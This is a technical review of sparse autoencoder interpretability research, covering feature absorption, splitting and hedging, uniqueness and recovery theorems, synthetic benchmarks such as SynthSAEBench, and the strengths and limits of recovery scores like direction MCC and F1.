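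Peng and colleagues point out that Chanin and colleagues had already used this identity to explain absorption. The version from Peng and colleagues lets the child be stronger than the parent by any factor, so only tilts away from the parent remain exact.

### Why an L1 penalty breaks up hierarchies

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches the same preference without assuming a generator. Dorrell asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, given non-negative activations and directions of length one. There is no encoder, so each input receives its best possible activations.

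Take two latents, $d$ and $j$, and let $m_j$ be the mean activation of $j$ over all inputs. If the dictionary is optimal, then

$$1-\cos\theta_{dj} \in \left[\min_{i:\,z_d^{(i)}=0}\frac{z_j^{(i)}}{m_j},\ \max_{i:\,z_d^{(i)}=0}\frac{z_j^{(i)}}{m_j}\right]$$

where $\theta_{dj}$ is the angle between their directions and $i$ runs over the inputs on which $d$ is silent. The interval is the range that $j$ covers while $d$ is off. For more than two latents the interval becomes a convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the activation patterns seen while $d$ is off.

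The planted pair of the first generator fails because the child is inactive whenever the parent is, which shrinks the interval to the single number 0. The directions are perpendicular, so the left side is 1. The pair could pass only if the two directions coincided. Dorrell concludes that a latent that fires only when another fires never appears in an optimal dictionary, whatever the angle between them. The absorbed pair passes, since $c$ ranges from 0 to 20 times its mean while $a$ is inactive, and the required value is 0.29.

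The reason is the tilt described above. Suppose we subtract a small multiple of the child's activation from the parent latent's activation, and turn the child's direction towards the parent's to compensate. The child is inactive whenever the parent is, so the subtraction never makes a zero activation negative, and the total activation falls. This change fails if the child sometimes fires alone and strongly enough.

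Splitting and absorption are two ways to reach a stable arrangement. Mutually exclusive latents with perpendicular directions satisfy the condition whenever some inputs activate none of them. Splitting creates such a set, with one latent per subcategory. In Dorrell's account, absorption does too, with one latent reserved for "none of the other subcategories". On this view, the S-latent that does not fire on "short" has a definite meaning. It represents words starting with S that lack their own latent.

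The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it applies to the activations an SAE learns. Because an L1 penalty shrinks activations, a weak parent's latent can stop firing while its child's latent still fires. The learned pair is then no longer a strict hierarchy and may pass the test, as with the strengths that ranged from 0 to 1.

Dorrell also explains why splitting continues as dictionaries grow. If two latents with different directions fire on one input, a single latent that points straight at that input can replace both with less total activation, by the triangle inequality. With enough latents available, the best dictionary therefore uses at most one on each input. It needs as many latents as the minimum number of rays from the decoder's constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ that together pass through every input outside a small ball around that constant. The size of the ball depends on the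 penalty.

The parent and child at constant strength lie on two rays, so splitting stops at two latents. A single feature that fires on more than half of all inputs usually needs two latents pointing in opposite directions, because the best constant is the median of the feature's values, which leaves inputs on both sides. Splitting goes much further with the standard generator, where an average input has 20 independent features active and nearly every vector lies on its own ray. An L1 optimum of unlimited width would have one latent per training vector and hardly any planted features. The planted basis meets the conditions of the uniqueness theorems, but those theorems all restrict the rival dictionary in some way. Dorrell describes the extreme widths as unrealistic, and a normal encoder could not always produce the required activations, but the result does not identify a width at which an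 L1-trained SAE should converge to the planted features.

To see whether real SAEs satisfy the condition, Dorrell tested one with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on a middle layer of GPT-2 small. He found no violations among the roughly 14 million ordered pairs formed by 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of tokens. The same SAE did produce violations on other data. There were 22 when Dorrell fed it vectors from two layers earlier and 146 with vectors from four layers earlier. On French Wikipedia, a latent for French loan words in English text fired so widely that a latent for "as" and "like" never fired without it.

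These failures show that the test can catch a strict hierarchy. A pass is weaker evidence than it might seem with 14 million pairs, because one token on which the child fires without the parent can be enough for a pair to pass. The result fits the theory that L1 training removes strict hierarchies, but it would fit equally well if GPT-2's own features were only loosely nested to begin with.

### The case against canonical units

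If broad latents keep splitting, there may be no right size at which to stop. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define canonical units as a list of features that is unique, complete and atomic (the features have no smaller parts). They test SAEs for completeness and atomicity.

To test completeness, they used a technique called stitching. They inserted latents from a larger SAE one at a time into a smaller SAE trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and checked whether reconstruction improved. If it did, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they called it novel. If reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already covered that information, and adding the latent counted it twice. Cosine similarity predicted the outcome fairly well. Latents whose cosine similarity with every direction in the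 smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve reconstruction, and the others tended to worsen it.

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found 657 novel latents in the larger one. Adding them all to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE was about 0.3. The smaller SAE therefore missed some content entirely and described other content too coarsely. Swapping the overlapping latents for their counterparts in the larger SAE almost always lowered L0, so the larger SAE described similar content with fewer active latents.

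Some overlapping latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, which suggested they were combinations. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. For example, it decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents such as scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also pointed in much the same directions as the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

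The evidence that small SAEs are incomplete is strong, and a testbed would show the same, since a dictionary with fewer latents than planted features must usually leave some out. The evidence against atomicity is harder to interpret. A meta-SAE run on a large version of the parent and child example would show that many children's directions share a component along $a$ under both generators, including the one that plants those tilted directions as separate features. Overlapping directions show that two features have something in common, but not that either is a compound. Prieto and colleagues found that a compressed network gives related features similar directions even when each is planted separately. The actual meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what makes the Einstein latent distinctive may lie in the remainder.

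Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task and look elsewhere for canonical units, if such units exist.

### The case for features that persist

Peng and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Besides the uniqueness theorem for dictionaries that fit exactly, they prove what they call a recovery principle for dictionaries that are too small. Suppose a generator has $N$ planted features and activates exactly $K$ of them on each input. An SAE with $m < N$ latents and at most $K$ active comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible reconstruction error. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ fires, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all features except the $m$ most common. Theorem 2 guarantees that the SAE recovers feature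 $i$, both its direction and its activation, to any chosen accuracy if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for a constant $C$ that does not depend on $m$ or $N$. As the SAE grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and the guarantee reaches rarer features. Common features should therefore stay in place, and new latents should mostly go to features that the smaller SAE missed. The novel latents of Leask and colleagues are what this theorem would lead one to expect.

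The proof first shows that if the SAE reconstructs a common set of $K$ features well, some set of $K$ latents must span nearly the same subspace. It then intersects these subspaces to isolate single features, much as the proofs for exact dictionaries do.

The theorem's guarantee is modest for actual SAEs. If the $i$-th most common feature has probability proportional to $i^{-2}$, the number of features covered grows only as $\sqrt{m}$. For $m = 131{,}072$, $\sqrt{m}$ is about 362, and the unknown constant could make the number covered much smaller. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of features than the theorem guarantees.

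Theorem 2 also excludes hierarchies, since it requires that, for any two features, each sometimes fires without the other. Theorem 3 covers hierarchies in which features form families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child active whenever the parent is. Each child must have a fair chance of being chosen, and the strengths must vary across the full range from 0 to 1. Because each family needs three latents, $T$ is now the total probability of all families beyond the $m/3$ most common.

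The more important adjustment is that Theorem 3 guarantees recovery of activations only. If a family is common enough, the parent and each child will have a latent that fires on nearly the same inputs, but the theorem doesn't determine the children's directions. In the proof, the sets of features that contain a given parent have only that parent in common, which isolates a line. The sets that contain a given child all contain its parent too, so they isolate only a plane, and the child's latent could point in many directions within it.

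A dictionary can thus fully meet the standard of Theorem 3 and still have a direction MCC below 1. If both children tilt away from the parent with $t = -1$, every latent fires on the right inputs, but the direction MCC for the family is 0.80. Peng and colleagues avoid this in their simulations with hierarchies by removing the parent's direction from both the learned direction and the planted child before comparing them. By that measure the absorbed child $c$ also scores perfectly, and absorption is visible only in the parent's activations.

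### Testing persistence in large SAEs

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on real models by training TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. These models turn a whole text into one vector. They used about 90 million texts and no L1 penalty.

In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger SAEs. Those figures are high, given that a second Gemini SAE of the same size, trained from a different random seed, matched only 87% of the first one's directions.

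They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across collections. For principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Features that were common in both collections were more likely to match, as Theorem 2 predicts.

We can't learn much about absorption from either test, because the threshold is too lenient to detect it. In the parent and child example, the absorbed direction has a cosine of 0.707 with the planted child, so it would count as a match. Peng and colleagues match by activation and require a correlation of 0.7, but this would miss absorption too, because the parent's latent, even with its gaps, has a correlation of 0.84 with the planted parent. Leask and colleagues used the same threshold of 0.7 for cosine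 in GPT-2, but they took a value above it as a sign that a larger SAE was describing old information in a new way, so some of the disagreement is over what to call such pairs.

In a third, more direct test, Peng and colleagues used three labelled hierarchies: the first letters of English words, cities with their countries and continents, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the latent that best predicted it and measured that latent's F1, which combines precision and recall, on new examples. Average F1 at every level of every hierarchy was highest at one of the two largest dictionary sizes, so larger dictionaries did not replace broad categories with narrow ones.

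Words beginning with "a" are an example of an intermediate case. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the latent for "a" fired.

| Latents | Active latents per input | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The middle row shows absorption. Its SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as". Measured against the directions in the largest SAE, each latent's direction was mostly the child's, with a smaller amount of the parent's, which corresponds to a $t$ of 0.4 to 0.5. In the largest SAE, the latent for "a" again fired on nearly all the words, alongside latents for the individual pairs. Peng and colleagues had predicted that lost parents would return.

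But the number of active latents rose with dictionary size. When they gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. They acknowledge that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. Their results show that parent and child latents can coexist in a large SAE, but not that width alone brings a parent back.

The largest Gemini SAE also contained 114,762 pairs in which one latent was active on most of another's inputs, including chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns. Dorrell found no strict hierarchies in GPT-2. These findings are compatible because Peng and colleagues required the parent to be active on only about 70% of the child's inputs, while a single exception can be enough to rule out a strict hierarchy in Dorrell's test. Peng and colleagues' SAEs also had no L1 penalty to discourage nesting.

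### How much the sparsity rule explains

The two sides trained their SAEs under different rules, and the example of parent and child features at constant strength shows how much this difference can matter. Each row below gives the quantity that training is meant to lower under that rule.

| Sparsity rule | Quantity | Planted pair | Absorbed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Mean L1 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
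| L0 penalty | Mean L0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| TopK, one active latent | Mean squared error | 0.05 | 0 |
| TopK, two active latents | Mean squared error | 0 | 0 |

Only the last rule gives the planted pair an equal chance. Merging the two latents always lowers an L1 penalty, but it doesn't help a TopK SAE that has room for both. This explains much of the disagreement. Leask and colleagues used GPT-2 SAEs with an L1 penalty, and Dorrell's condition predicts that such SAEs will replace nested features with narrower, mutually exclusive ones. Peng and colleagues used fixed limits, for which Dorrell's argument doesn't hold.

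The L1 penalty can't be the whole explanation, because absorption also occurs without it. The latent for "a" lost most of its words in a TopK SAE, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs trained with a penalty on L0. Like L1 training, these methods create pressure to use fewer latents than the planted description needs. The SAEs of Leask and colleagues were under this pressure in a second way, because the number of latents grew 128-fold from the smallest SAE to the largest, while the average number active on an input rose only from 35 to 44. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents in their SAEs from 32 to 128.

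The data also differed. An embedding of a whole text may combine more features than GPT-2's vector for a single token, and its features may be nested differently. Training L1 and TopK SAEs on the same vectors with the same average L0 would separate the effect of the L1 penalty from that of the TopK limit, but neither group did this.

Even then, if strengths are constant and two latents can be active, a TopK SAE gets the same loss from "dog" and "golden retriever" as from "other dog" and "golden retriever", so which pair it learns depends on the training run. If the strengths vary down to zero, as Theorem 3 requires, the absorbed version leaves some error and the SAE should recover the full parent feature. To count a missing parent as a mistake, an experimenter therefore has to plant parents that are sometimes weak, or children that sometimes appear without them.

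## When is a merged feature a real failure?

A merged feature is a latent whose direction mixes two or more planted features. An absorbed child is one example. Some merges describe the data as well as the planted basis does, while others lose information or combine unrelated features. Direction MCC can be the same in all these cases.

### Two checks

Suppose one latent, with direction $w = \cos\varphi\,a + \sin\varphi\,b$, replaces two perpendicular features $a$ and $b$ with activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its best activation is $\alpha\cos\varphi + \beta\sin\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of

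$$(\beta\cos\varphi - \alpha\sin\varphi)^2$$

The error is zero on every input only if $\beta/\alpha$ always equals $\tan\varphi$. So one latent can replace two features without loss only when their strengths keep a fixed ratio, as they do for the pair that always fires together with equal strength.

The first check is whether the learned activations alone are enough to compute the planted ones. For the equal-strength pair they are, because each planted activation is the merged one divided by $\sqrt2$. If the two features fire together but their strengths vary independently, the merged latent records only their sum, and a linear readout of that sum explains only half the variance in each strength.

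A dictionary can pass this check and still be wrong. For example, two latents at 45 degrees to a pair of independent sparse features keep all the information, because rotating them back recovers the planted activations. But they describe the data less sparsely, and each mixes two unrelated features. So the second check is whether the learned dictionary is at least as sparse as the planted one.

| Learned dictionary | Planted activations computable | At least as sparse | Direction MCC | Verdict |
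|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for two features that always fire with equal strength | Yes | Yes | 0.71 | Equivalent |
| One latent for two features that fire together with independent strengths | No | Yes | 0.71 | Information lost |
| Two latents rotated 45 degrees from two independent sparse features | Yes | No | 0.71 | Unrelated features mixed |

The first check should also require exact reconstruction. If every feature has strength 1 and $\varphi$ is 30 degrees, the merged activation is 0.87 for $a$ alone, 0.50 for $b$ alone and 1.37 for both. Without this requirement, the latent could pass because a lookup table can recover both features from that single number, even though the latent rebuilds none of the three inputs correctly. The requirement also makes the check easy to run. If the SAE rebuilds every vector and the planted directions satisfy the spark condition, anyone can recover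 the features by decomposing the rebuilt vectors with the planted list. In practice, the experimenter looks at reconstruction error first and sparsity second.

### Too few latents

Lossy merges are common when an SAE has fewer latents than the data have features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with one latent on two perpendicular features of strength 1, $a$ and $b$. Feature $a$ fired on 25% of inputs, and they varied how $b$ depended on $a$.

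| How often $b$ fires | What the latent learned |
|---|---|
| 20%, whether or not $a$ fires | $a$ alone |
| 20% when $a$ fires, never otherwise | $a$ plus about a quarter as much $b$ |
| 20% when $a$ fires, 10% otherwise | $a$ plus some $b$ if the L1 penalty is weak, $a$ alone if it is strong |
| 10% when $a$ fires, 20% otherwise | $a$ minus some $b$ |

They call this feature hedging. The latent covers its main feature and makes a partial bet on a related one.

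A little algebra accounts for the first two rows. With one latent and a decoder constant, an SAE can rebuild only points on a single line. The line with the smallest squared error follows the direction in which the data vary most, the first principal component. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the two activations, the angle between this direction and $a$ satisfies

$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2\,C_{12}}{C_{11} - C_{22}}$$

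Independent features have $C_{12} = 0$, so the latent points along $a$. (The decoder constant absorbs the average of $b$, and in the experiment it learned $b$ with a magnitude of 0.2.) In the second row, $C_{11} = 0.1875$, $C_{22} = 0.0475$ and $C_{12} = 0.0375$. The formula gives an angle of 14 degrees, so the latent's direction contains a quarter as much $b$ as $a$. This mixture lowers the squared error from 0.048 to 0.038.

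An L1 penalty helps only in the third row, where mixing in $b$ makes the latent fire on inputs that contain $b$ alone. In the second row, $b$ never appears alone, and in the fourth row, the negative component makes the latent fire less.

A hedged latent fails the first check, but so would a latent that pointed exactly along $a$, because one latent can't fully represent two features whose strengths have no fixed ratio. The latent along $a$ would detect $a$ better, but the hedged latent summarizes the data better and so has lower squared error. The low score in this case therefore comes from the objective.

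Adding latents to a dictionary makes absorption worse but reduces hedging, so it is hard to avoid both. Absorption comes from sparsity pressure and needs a hierarchy of features, while hedging comes from reconstruction error and needs only a correlation between them. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, train nested dictionaries in which the first few latents must also reconstruct the input by themselves. This protects broad latents from absorption, but Chanin and colleagues found that hedging is worse in the small inner dictionaries.

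To look for hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If an old latent had been hedging, its direction should lose the part that a new latent now covers. They measured how far the old directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement expected for random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the movement was much larger for SAEs with about 4,000 latents or fewer. It shrank as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. This fits the toy results, but without planted features nobody can confirm that the part the old latents lost was an error.

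### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents will also mix features if too few latents can be active at once. In the 50-feature experiment from *Sparse but Wrong*, the true L0 was 11. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 5, every latent was a mixture, and the mixtures had lower squared error than the planted directions. They also tried an L0 of 18, which produced some mixtures but left many latents correct, so setting L0 too high did less damage than setting it too low.

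In the five-feature version of the experiment, the latents mixed only correlated features. One feature was correlated with the other four, which were not otherwise correlated with each other. When L0 was slightly too low, the latent for each of those four picked up some of the first feature, with the same sign as the correlation, but nothing from the other three. The mixing disappeared when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso removed the correlation.

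They also prove that mixing lowers the error in a case with two features, two latents and only one latent active per input. The proof requires the features to fire together sometimes, but not to be correlated, so it predicts more mixing than the experiment found. Unlike the experiment, the proof allows no constants and strictly limits each input to one active latent.

The proof's numerical example is an awkward choice for showing failure. In it, $a$ fires alone on 40% of inputs, $a$ and $b$ fire together on another 40%, $b$ never fires alone, and all strengths are 1. This repeats the case of a parent and child at constant strength, so the best merge is the absorbed pair, which passes both checks. The 50-feature experiment is better evidence of failure because its mixtures leave error.

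The best L0 depends on the dictionary's width. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the least mixed dictionaries had an L0 near 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features that are active at once. Even these dictionaries hedged, because changing L0 can't make up for missing latents.

Mixed latents share components, so they overlap more than pure ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine between pairs of latents to find the right L0 without knowing the features. In the 50-feature data, this average was lowest at the true value of 11. On Gemma 2 2B, it rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200, roughly where the latents also predicted labelled concepts best. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. But the method assumes that the true directions barely overlap. If a model gives "golden retriever" a direction close to those of other dogs,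 a correct dictionary will look mixed.

### What SynthSAEBench leaves open

*SynthSAEBench* combines most of these difficulties. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, and no two siblings fire together. When a child fires, the generator multiplies its strength by the ratio of the parent's strength to the parent's average strength. Weaker random correlations link features across the full set.

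Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, arguing that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. Matryoshka SAEs did best in their tests. As detectors of planted features, the latents of these SAEs averaged an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.97, so the vectors contain enough information to detect these features much more accurately than the SAEs did.

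SAEs have since closed that gap. In the post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, David Chanin describes giving the benchmark to an AI agent, which raised F1 to 0.97 in about two days. Direction MCC rose less, from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin suspects some of the gain comes from tuning to this one generator.

#### How high can direction MCC go?

A commenter asked how latents could fire almost perfectly and still point in the wrong directions. Chanin replied that he had trained a decoder with 4,096 directions on the true activations, so there were no encoding errors, and it reached an MCC of only about 0.87. By that standard, 0.84 is close to the maximum.

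The limit comes from squared error and not from width alone. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, also built an SAE by hand from the first 4,096 planted directions, and it scores 1 by construction. A decoder trained to minimise squared error has a reason to move away from those directions. If a planted feature $f_i$ helps to predict the activations of features outside the dictionary, the best direction for its latent is

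$$w_i \propto f_i + \sum_{j\ \text{missing}} B_{ji}\, f_j$$

where $B_{ji}$ is the coefficient of $c_i$ in a regression of the missing activation $c_j$ on all the activations that the dictionary has. This is hedging again, this time with a perfect encoder.

If a parent has four missing children, one of which is nearly always active at about the parent's strength, each coefficient is about a quarter and the latent's cosine with the parent is 0.89. By my count of the tree, this applies to 1,696 of the 4,096 features, which would lower the average only to about 0.96. Missing children therefore explain only part of the drop to 0.87.

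#### Freedoms in the hierarchy

A wide enough dictionary would eliminate hedging, but it would not remove the freedom to tilt a child's direction towards or away from its parent's. That freedom is widespread in this benchmark because every tree feature except the roots has a parent. In total, 10,752 of the 16,384 features have one, including 3,968 of the first 4,096.

As before, tilting towards the parent works only if the parent is never too weak relative to the child. Here the parent is almost never too weak, because the child's strength is proportional to the parent's, with a typical spread of about 12%. A tilt of $t = 0.5$, which lowers the child's cosine to 0.89, would require a negative activation only if the child were twice as strong as its parent, about eight standard deviations from the average. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) turns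 off the proportional scaling, but this changes little. The strengths of parents and children then vary separately, but both still average between 4 and 5, usually with a small spread.

The firing rates create another near-equivalence. The generator assigns each feature a target rate that falls with its position in the list. The target is about 4.8% for the 64th root and about 1.8% for each of its four children. The children's targets add up to 7.2% of inputs, but the children exclude one another and fire only when their parent does, so their combined rate can't exceed the parent's. The generator partly compensates by raising each child's chance of firing to about 80% when the parent is active, and then keeps one of the firing children at random. At least one of the four fires 99.8% of the time when the parent is active, so this parent almost always has exactly one active child.

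The same happens through most of the tree. (These figures assume that the generator rescales its rates linearly to the published range. The targets then add up to 59 active features per input, but the conflict reduces the actual number to about 34, which is the published average.)

An active root usually brings a whole chain of four features with it, in nearly fixed proportions. A dictionary could therefore have one latent for each tree feature, pointing along the sum of that feature and all its ancestors, and keep the planted directions for features outside the trees. It would have the same 16,384 latents as the planted basis but need only about 13 active per input instead of 34. Because the proportions within a chain vary a little, it would lose roughly 2% of the chain's squared length, so strictly it fails the first check. But training an SAE limited to 25 active latents strongly favors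 a dictionary like this one, and the SAE will score lower for learning it.

#### Is the narrow dictionary a confound?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso anticipate the objection that SAEs with 4,096 latents can't be expected to recover planted features cleanly. They reply that imperfect recovery is "the target problem" rather than a confound, because the aim is to find training methods that learn clean features even when the dictionary is too small.

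This is a good answer to hedging. People who use SAEs want latents that stand for one thing, and real SAEs will probably always be too narrow. The hand-built SAE shows that clean narrow dictionaries exist, and a different objective might favour them. But the answer doesn't cover the children's directions, because no dictionary, however wide, can recover a child's exact direction from data that fit a range of directions equally well. A method that gets those directions right must select them by some other criterion, such as being nearly perpendicular to the parents.

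Training details also matter. When Korznikov and colleagues trained four designs on the same benchmark with their own settings, TopK came first and Matryoshka SAEs last. They used a different score, the average cosine between each planted feature and its nearest latent, but TopK's lead was large: 0.83 against 0.38 with 100 active latents. The best design in one study was the worst in another, so the benchmark results depend on more than which solution the data allow.

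### Two failures with a unique planted basis

Non-uniqueness is a weak justification for merged features when the planted features fire independently and their strengths vary continuously. Two studies used generators of this kind and still found very poor recovery of the planted features.

#### Independent features with unequal frequencies

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on 3,200 features whose firing rates ranged from about three in a million to 6%. All four explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which gives each latent its own learned threshold) and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%.

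As in the simple setting, the planted basis is unique, because almost no input has more than 50 active features. The SAEs also fail the first check, since 29% of the variance is missing.

But the share of features recovered makes the result look worse than it is. Under these firing rates, the most common 43% of features account for almost 99% of all firings. The remaining features are so rare that a finite sample may hold few examples of them, and ignoring them barely increases squared error. However, the features between the most common 8% and the most common 43% account for 44% of firings. TopK recovered most of them from the same data, so missing them is a real failure of the other three designs.

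It is harder to say why these SAEs did not find the planted directions. Twenty overlapping features are active at a time, so reading a feature's activation from its own direction adds interference with a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with a typical feature strength of 1. About 20 of the more than 3,000 inactive features will then read above 1.2 by chance, so even with a perfect dictionary, a simple encoder would often select inactive features over active ones. The planted directions might therefore have no lower training loss than the ones these SAEs found. If so, the fault is in the SAE's design rather than the optimization.

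#### Good reconstruction with hardly any recovery

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) studied when SAEs recover nested features and when they merge them. The generator plants 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, with strengths spread evenly between 1 and 2. Each feature normally fires on one input in 32, so about eight are active at a time. Plascencia varied the share of features that belonged to parent-child pairs, the L1 penalty and the number of latents.

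None of the 200 main training runs recovered the whole dictionary, and none produced a latent that was a clean merge of two features. Even in the best setting, only 3.6% of features on average had their own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the SAEs achieved it with far too many active latents, making their activations 10 to 28 times as dense as the planted ones. Training for twice as long made almost no difference. In a further 3,300 runs, which covered every combination of settings with a faster, more standard training procedure, the best average was 4.6%.

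These SAEs pass the first check because they preserve nearly all the information, but they fail the second because they spread each feature over many latents. The hierarchy doesn't explain this failure. The best recovery was 4.5% when all features were in nested pairs, which gave the children's directions some freedom, and 4.6% when every feature was independent. In the independent case, more than 32 features almost never fire at once, so the spark condition holds and the sparse solution is unique.

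Plascencia leaves the cause open but mentions the encoder as one possibility. A rough calculation for the independent case supports this explanation. The planted activations add up to about 12 per input. A dense alternative, with a positive and a negative latent for each of 64 perpendicular axes, reconstructs every vector exactly with activations that add up to about 28. At the strongest penalty tested, 0.01, the planted description's loss would therefore be only 0.16 lower than the dense alternative's. To achieve this, the encoder has to compute the right activations in one step, despite interference with a standard deviation of 0.54. The errors in the eight active features alone would add about 1 to the loss. An SAE of this kind therefore reaches a lower loss by reconstructing densely, and once it does, little moves its latents towards the planted directions.

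If this is right, an encoder that corrects its first estimate should recover more. One such correction step was among the changes that raised the scores on *SynthSAEBench*, but more elaborate encoders did not always help. According to Chanin's post, using more than three correction steps made the SAE explain more variance but follow the planted features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same with matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. Of the designs they tested, it had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both F1 and direction MCC. As they packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while both scores fell.

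## What do recovery scores reward and punish?

An SAE can score well on one of F1 and direction MCC but badly on the other, because F1 depends on when latents fire and direction MCC depends on where they point. Other testbeds report different scores, but every score stays at 1 under some changes to the planted answer and falls under others. Each score therefore defines an equivalence class of answers that count as fully correct, and this may not be the class that the data and assumptions allow.

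| Score | What it compares | Changes that leave it at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction MCC | Directions, paired one to one | Order, scale and sign |
| Maximum cosine with a threshold | Each planted direction and the nearest learned one | Order, positive scale, and any tilt within the threshold |
| Uniqueness | The planted feature nearest to each latent | Any change that keeps these features all different |
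| F1 of firing | The inputs on which a latent and its feature are active | Order, and any change of strength that keeps zeros at zero |
| Activation MCC | Activations, paired one to one | Order, scale, sign and a constant shift |
| $R^2$ from a linear probe | Planted activations and their best linear prediction from the learned ones | Any invertible affine map |
| DCI disentanglement | How many features each latent helps to predict | Order, elementwise distortion (if the probe is flexible), and several latents for one feature |

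### Scores based on directions

Korznikov and colleagues count a planted feature as recovered if its direction has a cosine above 0.8 with any learned direction, which allows the two to be up to 37 degrees apart. One latent can therefore count for two planted features if they are less than 74 degrees apart. In 100 dimensions with 3,200 random directions, a typical feature has about seven others that close. The score is a percentage of all planted features, so missing features lower it, whereas they don't lower direction MCC. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing such percentages with the mean cosines of 0.56 to 0.79 on *SynthSAEBench*, because the generators and matching rules both differ.

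Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report uniqueness alongside direction MCC. Each latent is matched to its nearest planted feature, and uniqueness is the number of different features matched divided by the number of latents. It detects duplicates but doesn't measure how close each match is, so 4,096 random directions would score about 0.88 on *SynthSAEBench*.

### Scores based on activations

To compute F1, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector of the planted feature nearest to it. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires, and

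$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The benchmark averages this over latents, so planted features without a latent cost nothing.

Activation MCC has the same form as direction MCC, with correlations in place of cosines:

$$\text{activation MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |\operatorname{corr}(c_i, z_j)|, \qquad n = \min(N, L)$$

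The ICA literature calls this MCC, so MCC figures from ICA papers can't be compared with those from an SAE benchmark. *ICE-BeeM* itself uses the name for two quantities. When their theory guarantees only a linear match, Khemakhem and colleagues first fit a linear map between the two sets of activations on half of the test data, then compute MCC on the other half. This second score allows for any affine map between the two sets, not just permutation and scaling.

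They also state that MCC is unaffected by transformations of single components, and give the example of factors $x_1$ and $x_2$ with learned values $x_2^2$ and $x_1^2$, which they call perfectly correlated. This is wrong because Pearson correlation is unaffected only by linear changes. If $x_1$ is symmetric around zero, its correlation with $x_1^2$ is zero. Invertible distortions can also lower the correlation. For example, a standard Gaussian factor has a correlation of 0.77 with its own cube. MCC with rank correlation gives 1 in that case, and it is the right version for theorems that guarantee factors only up to an elementwise distortion.

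To compute $R^2$, the experimenter trains a linear probe to predict each planted activation from all the learned ones, then averages the share of variance explained over features. If there are no more planted features than dimensions, and their directions are linearly independent, the planted activations are linear functions of the data. Any SAE that reconstructs the data exactly then gets an $R^2$ of 1, however badly it has mixed the features. With superposition, the score can instead be too low. A linear probe on 64 numbers can explain at most a quarter of the variance in 256 independent, equally variable features, even when a sparse decoder could recover all of them from the same 64 numbers.

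DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores computed from one probe. Let $R_{ji}$ be the importance of latent $j$ in predicting feature $i$. Disentanglement is

$$D = \sum_j \omega_j \left(1 - \frac{H(p_j)}{\log N}\right), \qquad p_{ji} = \frac{R_{ji}}{\sum_k R_{jk}}$$

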